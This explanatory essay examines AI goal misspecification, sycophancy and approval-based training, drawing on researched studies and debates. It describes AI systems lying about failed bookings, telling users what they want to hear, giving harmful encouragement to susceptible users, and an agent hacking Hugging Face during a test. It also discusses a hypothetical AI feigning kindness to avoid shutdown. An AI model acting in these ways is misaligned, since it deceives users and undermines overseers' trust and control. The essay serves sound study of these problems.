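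Such a machine would know that its reasoning has weaknesses. Its abstract concepts have vague edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short, so its conclusions can depend on where it stopped. If it announces the drip and everybody protests, including the engineers who built it, the protest is strong evidence that its reasoning went wrong somewhere. To carry on regardless, it must treat its conclusions as beyond doubt, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He expects a superintelligence to notice that this contradicts what it knows about its own weaknesses, and to redesign itself to remove the contradiction. He says his argument requires only that the machine be consistent, not that it have human morals.

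Kaj Sotala had argued for the opposite view alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but he came to accept part of the criticism. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) imagines programmers who train a machine on increasingly open-ended requests, asking it to put a red block on a green one, then to turn off the lights, then to write a sonnet and defend its choice of words. Each request requires some grasp of what the programmers have in mind. A machine that ignored enough context to interpret "happiness" as a drip would probably have written a sonnet when they asked it to move a block, and it would have failed its tests long before it could control anybody.

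### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument with the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care". A superintelligent genie might understand a wish better than the person who made it. That understanding makes the genie's picture of the world more accurate but doesn't change its goal. If its program ranks futures by the amount of pleasure in them, it will still rank them that way when it knows that the drip horrifies its programmers.

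The manager who was paid for fewer complaints shows that this is coherent. She knew the owner wanted fewer grievances, but she lengthened the complaint form because her bonus depended on the number of complaints. She didn't need to think herself infallible to do this. A machine could likewise doubt every belief it held and still have no reason to change its goal, because a goal is not a prediction that evidence can refute.

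In the discussion of his essay, Loosemore answered that this only repeated the claim he had shown to be incoherent. He said the issue was how a machine would behave once it knew its goals were rigid, not the rigidity itself. But that knowledge would matter to a machine only if it wanted its goals to match the intentions behind them. Otherwise it could recognise the mistake, as the manager recognises the flaw in her bonus, and keep exploiting it.

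Loosemore's argument works better if the machine's goal is to bring about whatever its programmers mean by "happiness". Their protests would then be evidence about the goal, and ignoring them would be a mistake. Bensinger replies that somebody first has to build a machine with that goal. The programmers can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write its first program, and "do what we mean" is also an instruction they have to turn into code.

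Loosemore proposes adding code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this absurd, because a machine that has to check its plans with its programmers before acting would also have to check any plan to rewire someone's brain.

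They are describing different designs. One machine scores each plan by how satisfied the programmers will be afterwards, so it has the same reason to rewire them as Hibbard's machine had to alter the woman who loved the sea. The other, Loosemore's, can carry out only plans that the programmers, as they are now, have approved. They would reject the rewiring, so this design avoids that failure. It still depends on the machine describing its plans fully and on the programmers understanding them, and Stuart Armstrong's marketing worlds show how a plan can win approval without being good.

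Sotala concluded that MIRI's supporters had conflated two claims. The first is that an AI can do harm without hostility, by not caring about something people value. He thinks most people would accept this, since builders pave over ants' nests without hating ants. The second is that it is very hard to make an AI care about human values in the right way, even for people who are very careful. The drip example does not support the second claim, because it shows only what would happen if somebody gave a machine a crude goal.

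Sotala still defended a weaker version, that human values are harder for a machine to learn and adopt than most other concepts. One of his reasons was an acquaintance with little emotional empathy, who had long believed that people cried deliberately to win sympathy. This person was charismatic and socially successful, and discovered the mistake only when a partner wept in their arms. Someone can therefore behave correctly for years with a badly wrong idea of what other people feel. Sotala also suspected that many people behave well only because others hold them accountable, so an AI might learn to behave well because it benefits from doing so while it is weak.

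### What language models changed

Sotala had given up the stronger claim partly because simple language programs were already learning a surprising amount about the world as a side effect of their training. Eight years later, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could explain why drugging everyone would not count as making them happy.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He did not accuse them of having believed that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He separated three problems that are easy to confuse:

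- getting an AI to understand what people value
- obtaining an explicit function that people can consult, which says how good any outcome is
- getting an AI to care about the outcomes that this function rates highly

An AI could solve the first problem without solving the second, because it might understand human values but lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers expected both the second and the third to be hard. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, but doesn't specify that she should arrive alive and unburned. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

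Unlike the broom, GPT-4 usually does what people intend, and it gives sensible answers when they ask whether an outcome is good. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to use such a model to judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person does. This would solve much of the second problem, though it would not make any AI care about the answers.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to end up in the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. Another participant pointed out that programmers could always have told a machine to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, but nobody had thought this solved much of the problem.

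The comparison with a phone call is unfair in one respect, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can read the whole plan and assess thousands of alternatives. Others in the discussion added that programmers could build the model into the machine's reasoning, or make the machine reason in words that people can read.

MIRI's own record also partly supports Barnett. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been right, machines that understood people's wishes would have arrived almost too late to help anyone write a goal, but researchers had years in which they could consult them.

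On the second problem, Barnett is largely right about ordinary cases, because a language model that checked plans would reject those involving paralysed faces or puppets. But Soares doubted that ordinary cases were the right standard. He thought the hard part was finding concepts that would stay good when a very powerful machine pursued them, and he doubted that ordinary people could do this directly either. With such a machine, small flaws in how a model represents human judgment might grow into large differences in the result.

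### Learning wellbeing from people's judgments

Before chatbots became common, researchers had tried to train a function of the kind Barnett described. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments about short written scenarios. For one part, people ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, and the researchers kept the rankings that others largely agreed with.

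They then trained language models to give each scenario a number, so that the more pleasant one in a pair got the higher number. If the numbers differ by *d*, the model's estimated chance that the higher one is more pleasant is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). A difference of 0 means 50%, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. The result is close to a wellbeing function, at least for pleasure. The best model ranked 82% of ordinary test pairs correctly, but only 67% of a set the researchers had selected to be hard for models, compared with 50% for guessing.

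Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did something similar with video in *How Would the Viewer Feel?* (2022). People recorded their emotional responses to more than 60,000 clips and compared the pleasantness of some of the clips. Programs first trained to recognise actions could learn to predict these responses, though their predictions could be improved. The judgments concerned the experience of watching a clip, so an optimiser that pursued favourable ones would produce pleasant viewing, which is a small part of a good life.

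Today's models would do far better than those of 2020, but they could still make rare mistakes that a test on ordinary examples would miss. Suppose a function judges nearly every plan correctly, but one plan in 10,000 is terrible and gets a perfect rating. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen plans has about a 90% chance of including none of these, so the function would probably look flawless. An optimiser that used the function to search a million plans would find about a hundred of them. If no correctly judged plan gets a perfect rating, the optimiser will choose one of the terrible ones.

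The harder ETHICS examples come somewhat closer to this situation, because the researchers looked for weaknesses instead of sampling at random. But they chose among scenarios that people had written and could easily compare. A powerful optimiser could create situations that nobody had described, including ones people would disagree about. Test cases chosen because people agree about them are the least useful for judging how a function would score a contested case such as Robert Nozick's experience machine.

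A better test would have a second program search for situations that score highly, and then ask people whether those situations are good. This would expose only the errors that the program could find and people could recognise.

### Two AIs that pass the same tests

Even if a function survived such a search, developers would still have to train an AI to pursue what the function rates highly, which was Barnett's third problem. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (Soares, 2023) describes two AIs that both seem to have learned to make people happy. During training, each tells jokes, buys flowers and listens to people who need to talk.

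The first AI pursues something it represents as happiness, but its concept differs from ours in unusual cases. The difference doesn't show while the AI is weak, but once it is powerful enough, it locks each person in a heavily defended cell and gives them large doses of opiates.

The second AI had a mixture of goals, such as acquiring energy and computer memory, but happiness was not one of them. Together, these goals happened to produce kind behaviour during training. When the AI gains more power, the balance between them shifts, and it spends most of the universe's resources on things that have little to do with anyone's happiness.

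Developers would need to correct the first AI's concept in extreme cases. For the second, they would first have to learn how to make an AI care about one particular thing instead of a jumble. Soares compares the second AI to humans, whose desires for sex and rich food once led them to have many descendants. People never had the goal of spreading their genes, so inventing condoms was not a misunderstanding of it. He also mentions a third possibility, an AI that wants something else entirely and acts kindly because it knows people would otherwise shut it down.

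Some readers thought his distinction was only a matter of degree, since both AIs have acquired the wrong goal. Another reader distinguished the AIs by how well they do what their developers rewarded. If the developers rewarded the first AI for making people happy, and drugged people count as happy, it does this well and the fault lies in the reward. The second AI would do badly by the same reward. This reading depends on whether drugged people in cells are happy, and a hedonist and a desire theorist would disagree about that.

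However one draws the line, both AIs weaken the argument from testing. Loosemore and Sotala were right that a machine which misunderstood everything would fail early, but Soares's AIs understand people well enough to pass the tests. If asked, the first might even explain that drugging people is not what they mean by happiness. This is possible because the concept it uses to answer questions can differ from the one that guides its actions.

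The fact that this could happen does not make it likely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that AIs now learn what people mean by ideas such as helpfulness and honesty very early, so these ideas have a better chance of shaping the AIs' motivations. Natural selection could not work this way in humans, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that could become a motive. This difference is a good reason to distrust the comparison with condoms. It makes success more likely, but does not show how likely.

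### Goals written in prose

If models understand ordinary language, developers can use it to describe good behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents that do this, and neither company tells its models to make people happy.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers its general-access Claude models, Anthropic says it wants Claude to consider what users are asking for, their deeper aims and their right to make decisions about their own lives. It also wants Claude to care about users' wellbeing, including over the long term. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn programming, there is no harm in just writing it. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find support elsewhere. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who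 is good for them, not out of compulsion.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly have to use judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The document's five values include human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. Earlier that year, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI had said that benefiting humanity was the company's own goal, not one that models should pursue independently.

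OpenAI's updated Model Spec, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is meant to avoid two opposite mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need help, while one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it and help them think, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

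Instructions like these deal with much of what went wrong in Nick Bostrom's series of goals. Nobody could read either document in good faith and conclude that electrodes were acceptable. Under both documents, the model takes wellbeing into account while helping a person, rather than trying to maximise total wellbeing. Because the documents give reasons as well as rules, a model can apply them to cases the writers never imagined.

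But they leave the hard comparisons to the model's judgment. Suppose a man tells his assistant not to let him order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under the Spec, the assistant checks with him first, then orders the cake if he says he wants it despite his earlier instruction. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that. The disagreement is about whether the man's earlier plan or his present wish better reflects what is good for him, which philosophers have not settled either. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when its values conflict.

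It is hard to establish what people would endorse on reflection if the AI can influence the reflection. A lonely woman might talk to an assistant every evening. It is kind to her, and over a year she comes to expect less from her friends and stops calling them. She would have been appalled if somebody had described this outcome to her at the start, but by the end she may say that she prefers her life this way. The constitution's advice about finding other support favours her initial reaction, but a model has to detect the change while each conversation still seems harmless. It also has to distinguish this change from that of a person who sensibly drops some bad friends.

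Wording a goal clearly does not ensure that a model will follow it, either. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, but *Claude's new constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI has said its models do not yet fully reflect its new Spec, and that it is looking for training methods that would help them absorb the Spec's principles. The same report says that one of OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test.

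When developers train a model on such a document, someone or something has to judge which answers fit it. Those judgments are a proxy for the document, just as the document is a proxy for what its authors wanted. The model might learn to care about the people it talks to, or just what a caring answer looks like to the judge. Either way, it could explain the document well, and its answers in ordinary conversations might be the same.

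## What has happened when AI systems were trained on users' approval?

Users judge AI systems by clicking, staying or pressing a thumbs-up button. They usually go by their immediate reaction, whereas a judge who marks answers against a written document can consult it. Companies have long used users' reactions to decide what to show people online, and more recently to train chatbots.

### From a click to a reward signal

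A social media company has far more posts than anyone can read, so a program ranks them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter, now called X, did this in April 2023. For each tweet, the program predicted how likely the user was to react in each of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking by such predictions is called engagement optimisation.

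Suppose a program gives 1 point for a like and 10 for a reply. A friend's holiday photograph has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.4. An insult aimed at the user's political party has a 2% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.82. The program ranks the insult above the photograph, even if the reply would be furious. If the user does reply, that adds to the evidence the program uses to predict replies to insults.

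Developers can change what a chatbot writes by giving the model a prompt, scoring each answer it produces, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is called the reward signal. In one method, people see two answers and pick the better one, and a second program, called a preference model, learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Scores can also come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that these buttons appeal to companies because users supply the data for free, satisfied users come back, and a model can learn to suit individual tastes.

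Training on users' approval can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. If frank answers about a quarrel get a thumbs-up 60% of the time and flattering ones 70%, training will make flattery more common. Researchers call the result sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes answers less accurate or works against the users' interests.

### What people click on and what they say they want

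Engagement would be a good proxy if people mostly clicked on things they valued. To test this, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking program would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

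The tweets the ranking program selected were about half a standard deviation angrier than those in the chronological list, and more of them attacked the other political side. The political tweets it selected also made readers angrier, and participants said they wanted them less than the political tweets in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking program made people spend more time on the site.

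Across all tweets, however, participants slightly preferred the program's choices, which also made them a little happier. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted to see, but a tolerable guide to the tweets they wanted overall.

Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and more happiness. It also contained less hostility, but mostly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement program had picked half of them, so a company with millions of posts might do better. It is also unclear whether the effects last. The researchers cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking program had no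 significant effect on hostility between political camps.

Facebook had already tried to find a better proxy. In January 2018 it announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family over passive viewing, and Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. But the program had to count something observable, such as comments and reshares, and bitter arguments produce many of both. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on leaked documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. The company replied that social divisions had existed long before Facebook. The documents are good evidence of what its staff feared, but they don't show whether users were better or worse off after the change.

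### ChatGPT in April 2025

The best-documented case of a company training too hard on users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune.

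In the first of two explanations, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* adds that OpenAI doubted any single default personality could suit 500 million users.

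OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came three days later and gave more detail. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

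Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. The frank answer wins on the main signal alone, and it still wins, by 10.5 to 10, if users' approval counts half as much as the main signal. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 14 to 13. A modest change in the weights reverses the outcome, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

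OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update on the basis of the favourable figures despite the testers' impressions. The user trial was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well on all of these. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, and its expert testers were meant to judge whether a new model's answers fitted those principles, but the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy in particular.

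By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and will hold back a model that behaves badly, even if users in a trial like it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data rather than other changes. The company also said it had seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases.

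### Training on users who are easy to please

Williams and colleagues studied what might happen if a company relied far more heavily on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the chatbot and rated the conversations, and the researchers then trained the model on those ratings.

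One group of simulated users wanted to book tickets, but the booking tool always failed. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence among users who approved of this.

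Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers reran the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The descriptions of these users contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

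To see why training can lead a system to treat susceptible users differently, suppose they approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of sensible advice 10% of the time, while for everyone else the figures are reversed. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone sensible advice gets approval in 88.4% of conversations, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets it in 11.6%. Giving harmful encouragement only to susceptible users and sensible advice to the rest gets approval in 90%, slightly more than giving everyone sensible advice. The harm would also be easy to miss, since an inspector who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

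The researchers tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking experiment, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

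Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved some scores, but the harmful advice continued.

Williams and colleagues also had one of the models write out its reasoning before answering. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but the result suggests that an AI's professed concern for people is weak evidence that it is helping them.

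The main limitation of these experiments is that they used only simulated users, some of which the researchers concede were unrealistic. When they repeated the experiment with larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters, harmful behaviour again increased substantially. They also cite a study with human judges by Wen and colleagues, in which training on people's approval led models to convince the judges that wrong answers were right. These results make the mechanism credible but don't show how often it operates in commercial chatbots, whose developers also use other reward signals.

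### Advice that people like

Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues measured how sycophancy affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

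In one of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a scale from 1 to 7, those whose actions it endorsed were about a point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to consult it again. In another experiment, telling participants that an AI had written the advice lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

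A company that used these ratings as a reward signal would train its model to make people less willing to apologise. This may not be bad for them, because some of the 800 may have been right about their quarrels. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may have arisen because the disapproving chatbot made people feel guilty.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot at all. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

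People who talked to the sycophantic version felt better after each conversation, and more understood, than people who talked to the neutral one. But at the end they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). They had also come closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family. The researchers attribute part of the lower satisfaction to participants comparing the people in their lives with the chatbot, which made them feel nearly as well understood.

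Several feared effects did not appear. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, showed no less intellectual humility and had no worse mood over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral chatbot. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from their disapproving chatbot. The loss of social satisfaction was small, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated.

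Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality would therefore do little to reduce sycophancy.

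### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

Companies also have records of how people choose to use chatbots outside experiments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used AI to sort 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, lead them to let Claude make moral judgements for them, or cause them to act against their own values. In one example, Claude confirmed a user's belief that government agents were following him. In another, it wrote every message in a courtship and told the user how many hours to wait before sending the next.

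Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had visibly acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it, but above average when they had visibly adopted a false belief. This suggests that ratings reflect harm mainly when people notice it, which was also the problem with parents' praise for soothing syrups.

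These figures have limits. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they could not tell what users did afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would reproduce the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts likely to lead a model to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more answers barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement. So this preference model did not correct the problem, but it also did not amplify what users seemed to like, as a reward based only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have done.

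### What a month of conversation does

Chatbots can also win approval by being friendly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder towards users. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and expressed interest in a relationship. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions and asked them to talk to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

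After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who compared the versions after only one conversation, as companies often do, would have overestimated how much people would like the warm ones later. Moderately warm versions were the most popular, ahead of the warmest.

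Over the month, however, people became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions, while feeling less understood by them. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health after four weeks. Wanting to continue is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is doing people good, though a little sadness at the end of a month of daily conversations does not amount to a disorder.

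Giving a chatbot personal information about its users seems to affect its appeal less than one might expect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations did not make it more appealing. In *Tailored to you* (2026), by Canfer Akbulut, Justine Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships over five days. The chatbot either knew nothing about them, remembered their earlier conversations, or had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

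The same problem affects research on loneliness. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) found relatively few studies that could establish whether chatbots change people's mental health. A 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues measured loneliness carefully and compared different ways of using a chatbot, such as typing and speaking, but had no group that didn't use one. Kirk and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots reduced loneliness, so some people may well benefit. Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to depression and anxiety, but unhappy people may be more likely to start such conversations.

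Another trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, found that people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice after talking to it for twenty minutes. According to Sharma and colleagues, neither that trial nor Kirk's found a lasting benefit to wellbeing. The trials don't rule out a benefit for particular groups, such as people with nobody else to ask.

### How much harm, and would better models do more?

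Even rare problems affect many people when hundreds of millions use chatbots. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a service with 100 million conversations a day had the same rate as Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. Many of the users might come to no harm. The researchers found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, but they could detect this only when people revealed it in the same conversation. Other chatbots may have quite different rates, because they behave differently and attract different users.

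The experiments estimate the effect on typical users, but only over a few weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a drop in social satisfaction of about a fifth of a standard deviation. That would matter a great deal if it lasted and affected everyone who uses a sycophantic chatbot, but it might fade as the novelty does. No one can use these results to calculate the total effect on all users, or to subtract the harm from whatever good the same chatbots do by explaining a diagnosis or helping someone find work.

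It is also uncertain how far the results apply to more capable systems. Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and Williams and colleagues used much weaker models. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with Claude that could mislead users rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether new models, new users or greater trust in AI explained the increase. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. This may reflect what companies chose to train for, rather than greater ability.

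Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, because a better optimiser would find more ways to win approval. A more capable model could also recognise susceptible users from subtler clues. But it might be better at noticing when advice will hurt someone, and developers could reward it for acting on that. Which effect matters more depends largely on what the training rewards. Training only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not reward a model for using its better understanding to protect a user who was happy with bad advice.

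## Can the goal be specified so that it is harder to distort?

A company whose chatbot has learned to flatter users can look for a better measure than the thumbs-up button. It can also train the chatbot less intensively, forbid it from using some methods, build in uncertainty about what people want, or stop treating happiness as the target.

### Measures that are harder to game

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, collects ways to keep a measure from being distorted by the people it rewards. One is to use several measures. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, the school has a reason to drop art. Adding even a crude measure of the time spent on art would weaken that reason. But extra measures don't help against a trick that raises all of them, such as cheating, which pupils can do in history as well as arithmetic.

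Choosing the measure at random makes distorting it less rewarding. Suppose the owner of the complaints office can telephone customers to count their grievances, but can't afford to do so every month. She announces that she will draw lots at the end of each month to decide whether the manager's bonus falls with every complaint or, one time in eight, with every grievance instead. Putting all the manager's effort into repair leaves 20 complaints and 40 grievances, while putting it all into suppression leaves 11 complaints and 110 grievances. On average, she loses pay for 22.5 items under repair and 23.4 under suppression, and no mixture does better than repair alone. So she fixes the billing system, even though the owner seldom makes the calls.

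A more inventive manager could lower both figures by encouraging her angriest customers to take their business elsewhere, since former customers neither complain nor receive calls. Manheim adds that people may think it unfair to have their pay decided by lot.

An employer can also keep the measure secret, or decide only after the work is done how much each result counts. Employees who don't know what will count do best by pursuing the goal as they understand it. But they can often work out a secret measure by watching who gets rewarded. Deciding afterwards delays feedback and leaves room for favouritism. Secrecy is an especially weak defence in AI training, because training can fit a model to a measure that nobody described to it.

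Using independent surveyors can stop a government from doctoring its own happiness index, which Frey and Gallus feared, but it doesn't stop respondents from exaggerating. In *Happiness and Public Policy*, Stutzer (2019) imagines a scheme that gives unhappy regions more public money. Residents could then profit by claiming to be less happy than they are, and Stutzer knows of no survey method that would give them a reason to be honest. He would keep wellbeing surveys as one source of information among several, with no direct link to decisions. Manheim likewise suggests using doubtful measures as warnings, like a strange engine noise that shows something is wrong but not what. But warnings can also become targets. Britain's phonics check, a test meant to find young children at risk of reading difficulties, soon became a way to judge their schools.

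Delaying measurement defeats tricks that wear off. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most of the warm chatbots' extra appeal had gone by the twentieth conversation. However, *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out that wellbeing changes slowly while companies revise their systems quickly. Wellbeing also has many causes outside any one product. If a teenager who uses Instagram changes how she eats, the cause may be the pictures she sees there or a break-up.

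A randomised trial can separate such causes, but it has to be large. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises life satisfaction by 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 2. The company would need about 25,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It could hardly run a trial that size for every change it makes. A chatbot that raised people's scores by persuading them to expect less from life would also still pass the trial.

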